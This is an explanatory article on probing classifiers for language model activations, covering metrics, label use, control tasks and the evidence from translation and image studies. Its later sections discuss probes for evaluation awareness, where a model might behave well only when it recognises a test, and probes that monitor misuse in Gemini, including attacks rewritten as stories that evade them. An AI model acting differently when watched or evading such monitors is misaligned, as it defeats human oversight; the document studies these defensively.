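# Supervised and unsupervised probes for measuring what language models represent

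## What a probe is meant to measure

A probe is a small function that reads a property of a text, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a sentence, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes because a model's output is only indirect evidence of what happens inside it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Since then, researchers have trained most probes on labels that people supply, such as thousands of words each marked as noun or verb. Newer methods look for structure in the same numbers without such labels, partly in the hope of reading a model's answers to questions that people cannot answer. Researchers often compare the scores of the two kinds of probe, but the comparison means little unless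 it is clear what the scores measure.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Virtually all current models, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains, use a design called the transformer, and the most common variety learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, layer ℓ does this:

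h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP part (a small neural network) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds to the output of the earlier layers. A token's vector at layer ℓ, written h(ℓ), is called its activation or hidden state at that layer.

In a model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Researchers who want to study a whole sentence therefore usually take the activation at its last token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) does this with pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end with a full stop, so any difference between their last-token activations must come from earlier in the sentence.

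### Fitting a probe and scoring it

To fit a probe, a researcher runs a trained model over a set of texts and stores its activations. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. They studied image classifiers, but the same method applies to text.

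A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant for each class, then converts the sums into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, this is equivalent to comparing one weighted sum with a threshold. When labels are available, researchers usually fit the probe by choosing the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability that the probe gave to the correct label). They then score the probe on examples held out from fitting.

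Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 per cent and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what it is compared with. If 85 per cent of the examples have the same label, a function that ignores the activations and always gives that label scores 85 per cent, so many studies report this majority baseline next to the probe's accuracy.

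AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 99 of 100 command sequences are safe and one is malicious, a detector that gives them all the same score, and so calls them all safe, is 99 per cent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe can also rank every example correctly and still be inaccurate because its threshold is in the wrong place.

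An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. Vicidomini fitted a direction on affirmative statements, applied it to negated ones and got an AUROC of 0.079. Multiplying the scores by −1 raises it to 0.921.

### Four questions behind one score

Saying that a model "knows" a property because a probe scores well conflates several claims. We should ask separately whether the activations contain the information, whether a simple function can read it, whether the model uses it, and whether the model represents it as true. The first three questions follow the distinctions in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) between carrying information, carrying it in a format that other parts of the system could use, and actually using it. Truth probes raise the fourth.

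The question of presence has an exact form. The entropy of a label, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), is the average uncertainty about it in bits; a yes-or-no label with even odds has an entropy of one bit. Let H(T|R) be the uncertainty that remains once the activation R is known. The mutual information between label and activation is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that probing amounts to estimating the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a model's representation R. The true probabilities are unknown, but a probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than H(T|R), the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T), the total uncertainty about T, therefore gives a lower bound on the information. For English part-of-speech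 tags, they estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits. A probe on the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so by this estimate the activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

The trouble with this definition comes from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a text can lose information about its label but can't add any, so no layer's activations can hold more information about the label than the text did. Pimentel and colleagues show that if no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a safe assumption for long vectors of real numbers, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations, so both hold the same amount of information. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself,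 and the proof doesn't require BERT to have learned anything. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the more extreme example of a code that assigns every sentence its own integer, which has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do. Whether the activations for a whole sentence contain information about a property therefore doesn't depend on the model.

Models, and layers within a model, differ in how easily information can be extracted from them. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, the raw contents of an image file printed as rows of digits and letters. They note that the dump holds more information, but only the picture can warn a person in time. Whether the scene includes a lion is at most one bit of information, and both versions contain it. A network's later layers are somewhat like the picture, and its earlier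 layers are like the dump. The later layers may lose detail, but what remains is arranged so that a weighted sum can detect the lion. In the image networks that Alain and Bengio tested, linear probes did better on deeper layers.

A linear probe can predict a property better from a later layer even when that layer holds less information. Suppose an early layer holds two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with even odds, and the property is whether they match. These two bits determine the property. But a linear probe, which thresholds a weighted sum of a and b, classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, and its AUROC is always 0.5. If a later layer keeps only the product a × b, one of the two bits is permanently lost, but a linear probe can predict the property perfectly.

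*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the family of functions an observer may use, such as all linear functions. The usable information in an activation is the amount by which seeing it lowers the best cross-entropy that functions in the family can achieve. This equals ordinary mutual information when the family contains every function. With a restricted family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. The paper's example is an intercepted message in cipher, which contains the enemy's plans in full but is of no use until someone decrypts it. Truth in language models seems to behave similarly. *DePass* (2025) reports that linear classifiers on several Llama and Qwen models separated truthful from untruthful statements better at greater depth, with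 accuracy often above 90 per cent in the middle and late layers.

Readability always depends on the family of functions used to read the information, which weakens the evidence from negative results. Barez and colleagues point out that when a linear probe fails, the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

A probe can find a property in a model's activations even if the model does not use it. The probe is trained after the model's own training has finished, and later layers may ignore the information it finds, which Barez and colleagues describe as "leftover" from earlier processing. To learn whether the model relies on a property, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Some purposes do not require this test. An alarm that flags dangerous behaviour needs only a detectable signal, whether or not that signal causes the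 behaviour.

The fourth question, whether the model treats a claim as true, is the hardest to state. A model that continues the sentence "Many children think the Sun is a planet" has to represent the claim that the Sun is a planet in some way, and may well use that representation to choose the next word, without treating the claim as true. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ordinary probing yields concepts ("cat") more readily than whole propositions ("the cat sat on the mat"), and only a proposition can be true or false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates belief from other representations by its standard of correctness, under which a belief that is not true is defective.

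Mutual information doesn't measure whether a representation is correct. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, but we would naturally say they misrepresent where it is. Similarly, multiplying a score by −1 preserves its information about truth but makes it wrong nearly every time the original was right.

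Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria, which require that the activations carry the information and that the system use it. She also defends a criterion of misrepresentation, which the paper rejects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity across subjects as criteria, and warns that many internal structures will nearly satisfy the kind of coherence that current probing techniques look for. For example, a direction that separates true from false sentences in one dataset might instead track what most people believe, or what a character in the prompt has just said, and its score on that dataset would be the same.

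### Where labels enter

Labels can be used to build the data, fit the probe, choose among several fitted probes, and score the chosen one. A supervised probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, is fitted using labels for the property being measured. An unsupervised probe is fitted without them. The word "unsupervised" usually refers only to the fitting, so labels may still be used in the other three steps.

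Vicidomini is unusually explicit about what supervision the method uses. The method subtracts the activation of the false sentence from that of the true one in each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Mislabeling a pair changes its difference from d to −d, but since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = ddᵀ, the method finds the same direction. The fitting therefore uses no information about which sentence is true. But whoever wrote the pair had to know which sentence was true, for example that the Sun is a star. One further bit of supervision decides which end of the direction counts as "true", and the final score needs labels for every test pair.

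In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method that looks for a probe giving confident and opposite answers to a statement and its contradiction. They trained the probe without labels but used labels at every other step. They filtered their school mathematics problems so that each question had one correct and one incorrect solution, read activations from the layer where CCS performed best on the unmodified problems, chose the probe's sign that gave the higher AUROC, and scored the result against the true answers.

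Using labels to choose a probe's layer and sign is easy to overlook because it involves so little supervision, but it can still raise the score. Picking one of 29 layers and one of two signs takes fewer than six bits, while a probe has thousands of weights to fit. Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within 45 pairs and reran the whole procedure 200 times, including the search for the best layer. With these random labels, the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.588, and one run in twenty passed about 0.66. The real labels gave 0.938, far outside that range. Choosing the best of several random seeds by their accuracy would inflate a result in the same way.

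Taking the better of two signs also guarantees an accuracy of at least 50 per cent on a yes-or-no task, because the two accuracies add up to 100 per cent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the best CCS accuracy over all layers and both signs as 67 per cent on the mathematics set GSM8K; 63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions; and 53 on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. The Alpaca result is only three points above that minimum.

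*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) stretches the word further, calling a probe "unsupervised" when its training data are synthetic and "supervised" when they come from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. A reader who wants to compare two results therefore has to check each of the four places instead of relying on the name. Every method needs known answers in one of those places, scoring. Canavan and colleagues graded every probe against known answers, and they note that nobody would have those answers for tasks beyond human ability, which are the reason for wanting unsupervised methods.

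## How to train and read a supervised probe

Once a researcher has saved a model's activations, fitting a supervised probe to them takes little time. The probe's score depends most on which labels, layer and token the researcher chooses before fitting, and which test data they choose afterward.

### From labelled texts to activations

The researcher first chooses a property and collects texts labelled for it. For grammar, the labels may come from linguists, who are accurate but slow, or from automatic taggers, which are fast but make mistakes. For properties such as truth, researchers often build the texts in pairs. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from a model's training data to its answers, pairs each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answer comes from the model's own output where possible. Because half the examples have each label, the majority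 baseline is 50 per cent.

The frozen model then processes each text once, and the researcher saves the activations for the probe to learn from. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, and reading saved activations is much faster than rerunning the model on each pass. Alain and Bengio, for example, could run about 100 images per second through the image classifier ResNet-50, but could read the saved activations of 6,000 images per second from disk.

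A model with 80 layers produces 8,000 activations for a prompt of 100 tokens, and the researcher has to decide which ones to give the probe. For a property of a single word, the natural choice is that word's activation. If the model splits the word into pieces, the word has several activations. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) tried both averaging the pieces' activations and keeping only the last one. For a relation between two words, such as a verb and its subject, they joined the two words' activations end to end. For a property of a whole text, most researchers use the last token's activation or average over all tokens.

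A position that works for one model can fail for another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes on the last token of the prompt to test whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. In five of the six models, the probes did best in the middle or late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and were close to chance in the rest. A probe's failure at one token and layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

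The researcher first divides the labelled examples into training, development and test sets. The usual procedure is to fit one probe per layer on the training set, pick the layer that scores best on the development set, and report that layer's score on the test set. *LUMOS* follows this procedure, which avoids the inflated scores that come from picking a layer and reporting its score on the same examples.

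### The softmax probe

The standard supervised probe gives each label c its own weights w(c) and constant b(c). For an activation h, it computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

s(c) = w(c)·h + b(c)

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

Fitting means choosing the weights and constants that minimise the average cross-entropy over n training examples, where yᵢ is the correct label of example i:

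L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Suppose two labels have scores of 2 and 0. The probe gives the first label a probability of 0.88. If that label is correct, the example adds 0.13 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and if it is wrong, the example adds 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the sum. With only two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, and the method is the same as logistic regression.

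This loss has no bad local minima, meaning no settings of the weights where fitting could get stuck although better settings exist elsewhere. To see why, write out the loss for one example:

−log p(y) = log Σₖ exp(s(k)) − s(y)

The probe's loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Each score is a linear function of the weights, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the scores is convex. It stays convex after subtracting a linear term and averaging over examples. If some setting B of the weights had a lower loss than A, the straight line from A to B would slope downwards. The loss can't rise above that line, so it would fall as soon as the weights moved from A towards B, which means A couldn't be a local minimum.

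Convexity matters when comparing layers because it means one layer's probe can't do worse than another's just because the optimiser got stuck, provided it ran for long enough. Alain and Bengio declined to use probes with several layers partly because their loss isn't convex. In a probe with one hidden layer, for example, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every prediction, and so the loss, unchanged. Halfway between the original and swapped settings, the two units are identical and the probe usually predicts worse. A convex loss can't rise between two settings with equal loss, so this loss isn't convex, and different random starting points can lead to different probes.

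The guarantee applies only to the training loss. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, stopping training early, or using fewer coordinates. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen coordinates per layer in one network, where most layers had more than 100,000.

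### The difference between two means

A simpler method needs no optimisation. For a yes-or-no property, the researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The probe's score for a new activation h is v·h. A natural threshold is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. The method, called difference-in-means, is still supervised because it uses labels to determine which examples go into each average.

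In an example with two-coordinate activations, the positive examples are (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the negative ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The class means are (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and their difference is v = (2, 0). The positive examples score 4 and 6 and the negative ones score 0 and 2, so a threshold of 3 separates them.

If (3, 1) moves to (5, 3) and (1, 1) moves to (3, 3), the class means change, but their difference is still (2, 0). The positive examples now score 4 and 10, and the negative ones score 0 and 6. The threshold moves to 5, so the probe misclassifies two of the four points. Logistic regression can still separate them with the weights (1, −1), which score both positive examples 2 and both negative ones 0. Difference-in-means ignores the second coordinate because its average is the same in both classes, but subtracting that coordinate cancels variation in the first that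 is unrelated to the label.

Logistic regression can use such correlations only if it has enough examples to estimate them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. With 32 activations of several thousand coordinates each, many directions separate the training data perfectly, and the labels alone can't determine which will work on new prompts. Difference-in-means gives a single direction, and when the two prompts in a pair describe the same task, subtracting also cancels much of what the task contributes to the activations.

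### Comparing layers in image networks

Alain and Bengio trained probes on the activations of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and used the same classes as the probes' labels. The probes therefore measured how easily one could read the network's own answer from a weighted sum of the activations at each depth. On held-out images, the probes' error was 0.99 at the input, compared with 0.999 for random guessing. It fell to 0.94 after the first block of layers, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. Alain and Bengio inferred that each block makes the classes a little easier to separate, even though the training loss applies directly only to the final output.

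Part of that fall comes from how they prepared the activations. Each layer of an image network holds a grid of positions with several channels, and they reduced every channel to one number to keep the probes small. At the input this leaves three numbers, for red, green and blue, which aren't enough to recognise a lion. The last blocks leave 2,048. But the number of channels can't explain the whole fall, because the error also dropped from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

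A probe's low error on a trained network doesn't show that training produced the features it uses, because probes can also do well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes in a network for recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset while the network's weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the layers, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying a ReLU to random combinations of pixels gives a linear probe new features, some of which happen to separate the digits. Many researchers therefore also probe a copy of the model with random weights.

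Comparing probes across layers can also reveal a fault that isn't visible in the network's output. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer digit classifier, which was too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

### Grammar in translation models

Those experiments used the network's own training labels. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues instead probed for properties that their translation models never had to output. They trained the models on transcripts of TED talks, froze them, and took each word's activation from the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. A classifier then predicted the word's part of speech, or its full morphological tag, which also records features such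 as gender, number and case. Their Arabic data had 42 part-of-speech tags and 1,969 morphological tags.

The classifier had one hidden layer, typically with 500 units. Belinkov and colleagues reasoned that if a representation is good, a nonlinear classifier should extract useful information from it. They also tried a linear classifier, which scored lower but showed similar trends. In the 2019 study they switched to logistic regression, to focus on the representations rather than on achieving the best score. They argued that a stronger classifier usually raises all the scores without changing which representation scores highest. Belinkov later cautioned that the ranking can reverse under measures that correct for what the probe itself learns.

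Some encoders stored a separate vector for every word, and others built each word's vector from its characters. For Arabic-to-English translation, with tags from human annotators, the classifier reached 80.31 per cent accuracy on the word-based encoder and 93.66 per cent on the character-based one. With tags from an automatic tagger, the scores were 89.62 and 95.35. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew system, the gap between the two encoders was 14.3 points over all words but 37.6 points for words absent from the training data.

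Belinkov and colleagues inferred that characters help a model learn word structure, especially for rare words. The classifiers' errors support this explanation. Arabic attaches its definite article to the noun as the prefix "Al-", and the classifier trained on the word-based encoder often mistook such nouns for nouns without an article. The classifier trained on the character-based encoder rarely made this mistake, because that encoder could detect the prefix even in an unfamiliar word. The difference was small for common words because the word-based encoder had seen them often.

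Belinkov and colleagues also compared the layers of two-layer encoders. Probes usually tagged words more accurately from the first layer than from the second. Accuracy was 95.1 against 94.6 per cent for word-based French, for example, and 93.6 against 93.5 for word-based German. For the character-based Czech encoder, the second layer did better, with 80.6 per cent against 79.1 for the first. Yet adding a second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers mainly represent word structure and higher ones meaning.

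The suggestion about meaning went beyond the evidence, since some of the gaps are tiny and part-of-speech tags can't measure how well a layer represents meaning. The 2019 study added some labels for meaning, such as tags that distinguish a person's name from a place name, and found that higher layers did represent word meaning and long-range relations better.

The most instructive comparison was with an autoencoder, which Belinkov and colleagues trained to read an Arabic sentence and reproduce it. It copied almost perfectly, but its activations gave less accurate tags than those of the translation systems. The same happened in other languages. For German, tagging accuracy was 93.5 per cent when the system translated into English and 89.3 per cent when it copied. For Czech, the figures were 75.7 and 71.8 per cent.

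They concluded that a model learns more informative representations by learning to translate well, but not by learning to copy well. "Informative" here has to mean easy for a probe to read, because the autoencoder must have kept the identity of the words to reproduce a sentence, and the words determine the tags. Grouping words into categories such as nouns and verbs helps a system translate them, but it can copy them without doing so.

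The 2019 study also shows how to put such accuracies in context. A logistic regression probe on a German translation model tagged 94.0 per cent of words correctly. Giving each word its most frequent tag reached 88.4 per cent, and a system trained specifically for tagging reached 98.3 per cent. The probe's accuracy is therefore more modest than it first appears, a little over halfway from the most-frequent-tag score to the trained system's.

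### Probing for evaluation awareness

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still save activations, fit a direction at each layer and compare the layers, but many now probe for properties that are harder to label than parts of speech. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only during the test.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. One of their training sets asks the model whether it is undergoing an evaluation and supplies the answer, "(A) Yes" in one version and "(B) No" in the other. They took activations at the answer, computed the difference between the two versions' mean activations at every layer, and scaled it to length 1. To classify a new prompt,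 they took the dot product of each token's activation with this direction and averaged the results.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. The best direction from the yes-or-no question came from layer 23 and had an AUROC of 0.816, while a direction built from SAD's own questions reached 0.829. Random directions averaged 0.517, and prompt length alone gave 0.584. The researchers concluded that the model represents the difference between tests and real use.

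That comparison gives the probes an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues used the SAD labels to choose the best of the 80 layers and then reported the probes' score on the same labels, but they tried the random directions only at that layer. They also used SAD to set the classification threshold, though this doesn't affect AUROC.

The test prompts can also be told apart by their vocabulary. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on word counts from the same SAD prompts, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguish them. Noël's classifier learned from SAD labels, unlike the direction from the yes-or-no question, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But a direction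 that responds to multiple-choice format would do well on this test without representing evaluation.

In the main experiment, Noël varied the prompts used to build the direction, writing six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. Combining these around identical task text gave 36 directions per model. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37.

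The wording also determined whether larger models appeared more aware. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with a single set of contrasting prompts, and reported a correlation of +0.600. This fell only to +0.561 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. Noël didn't rerun those 15 models, so it is unknown whether the correlation would hold with different wording.

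Results on other tasks give more reason for caution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will later produce a certain marker in its output. The best of ten probes, which read the position just before the model starts its reasoning, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, although one of them reached 0.931 on a single benchmark. Testing that direction only on that benchmark would have greatly overstated how well it works in general.

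### Probes in deployed systems

Companies also use supervised probes to watch for misuse. A probe reuses activations the model already produces, so it takes far less compute than having another language model check every request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

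The probes were trained in the conventional way, by minimising cross-entropy on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages these sums over the prompt. It missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks, but 99.13 per cent of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code.

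The failure comes from averaging the scores of all tokens. Suppose that 100 tokens of an attack each score +10 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 that the code would score alone. Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines tokens. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The probe they selected for further experiments computes such a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the attack's score.

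| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
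| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. Keeping only the highest value risks false alarms on long prompts, which contain many values that could trigger one. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every attack in a long prompt, but also flagged 82.14 per cent of harmless long prompts.

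A deployed probe needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions at 2. The weighted error in the table uses the same weights, so a company with other priorities might rank the classifiers differently.

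Training these probes is no longer a convex problem, so the result depends on the starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. For the median design, this lowered the test error by only 0.3 percentage points. Changing the design made a much larger difference. The median version of the best design had an error of 2.5 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the linear probe that averages over tokens.

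A probe can be used in a cascade, where it classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything, although the error bars were wide. Attackers who adapt remain a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46 per cent of them, and Flash missed 20.65 per cent.

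*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains a linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on the joined activations of all layers, so nobody has to pick the best layer. Another classifier, a fine-tuned version of the same model, labels whole exchanges with probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. This makes it easy to label large amounts of text, as automatic taggers did for the translation models, but the probe also learns the other classifier's mistakes.

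## How to separate what the representation holds from what the classifier learns

A supervised probe's score depends both on what the activations hold and on what the probe learns from its labels. If every word in a language had only one part of speech, and a model's activations only identified the current word, a probe with enough labelled text could memorise a tag for each word and score almost 100 per cent, even though the model had learned nothing about grammar. Real languages are fairly close to this. In the German data from the last section, giving each word its most frequent tag was right 88.4 per cent of the time.

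Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Researchers have developed several checks to estimate how much of a probe's score could come from what the probe itself learned.

### Untrained models and word identity

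A sensible first check is to fit the same probe to a copy of the model with random weights, where nothing the probe finds can come from training. Probes on Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network already scored surprisingly well, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same with text in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They used LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and update their activations at each word. They trained separate LSTMs to predict the next word, translate, predict a neighbouring sentence or copy their input, and left others untrained. They then used a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's part of speech from the LSTM's activation at that word.

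When the classifier was trained on all of the tagged newspaper text, it reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on the best language model and 93.8 per cent on an untrained LSTM. Most of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on the model having learned anything. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 89.9 per cent, so the untrained network seemed to provide some information beyond word identity.

The gap became much wider when Zhang and Bowman trained the classifier on only 1 per cent of the tagged sentences. Accuracy with the best language model was still 94.8 per cent, but with the untrained LSTM it fell to 74.5 per cent, below the 81.8 per cent now achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag.

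Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM mixes the current word with its neighbours in a random but fixed way, so all of these words can be identified from its activations. A classifier trained on many examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags, but one trained on few examples can't. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from an activation. The classifiers did better with activations from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from making neighbouring words easier to identify.

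Untrained models can also expose a mistaken explanation. The translation studies in the last section usually found better tagging from an encoder's first layer than from its second, and took this as a sign that lower layers specialise in word structure. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in their untrained networks, with tagging accuracy of 93.7 per cent from the first layer and 90.5 per cent from the second. Training can't have produced that difference, so the network's design may be enough to explain the pattern in trained models too.

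In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) drew on these experiments to warn more broadly that a probe may succeed because the classifier itself has learned the task. An untrained model's score is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how much a particular probe can memorise from the trained model's activations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

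Hewitt and Liang measure this by keeping the activations and replacing the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw a random tag for each distinct word and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might become a verb and "run" a preposition in every sentence. They draw the tags in the proportions found in the real data.

This is a control task. Its labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is close to the share of test tokens whose words also appeared in training, because the probe has to guess the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

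selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions. These are their results for its first LSTM layer, with selectivities computed before rounding:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
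| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Linear probes and probes with 1,000-unit hidden layers were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the probes with hidden layers learned the meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones, so their accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. ELMo's activations have 1,024 coordinates, so a linear probe for 45 tags needs about 46,000 weights, while a probe with the hidden layer needs more than a million.

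The smaller probes in the last two rows lost almost no accuracy on the real tags. A linear probe restricted to rank 10 has to compress each activation to ten numbers before scoring the tags. Hewitt and Liang concluded that hidden layers of several hundred units, like those in the 2017 translation study, were larger than tagging required. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly didn't help.

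Simple probes aren't always sufficient, though. Hewitt and Liang also had probes find each word's grammatical parent, for example the verb on which a subject depends. Their control task attached each distinct word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the choice made at random and kept for every occurrence. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix of weights, found 89.0 per cent of the real parents and had a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with two hidden layers found 93.9 per cent but had a selectivity of 1.9. Some of the extra accuracy may come from syntactic information that the bilinear probe can't extract, and choosing probes by selectivity alone would miss that information.

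Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first LSTM layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because it makes word identity easier to read, and word identity is a good clue to the tag.

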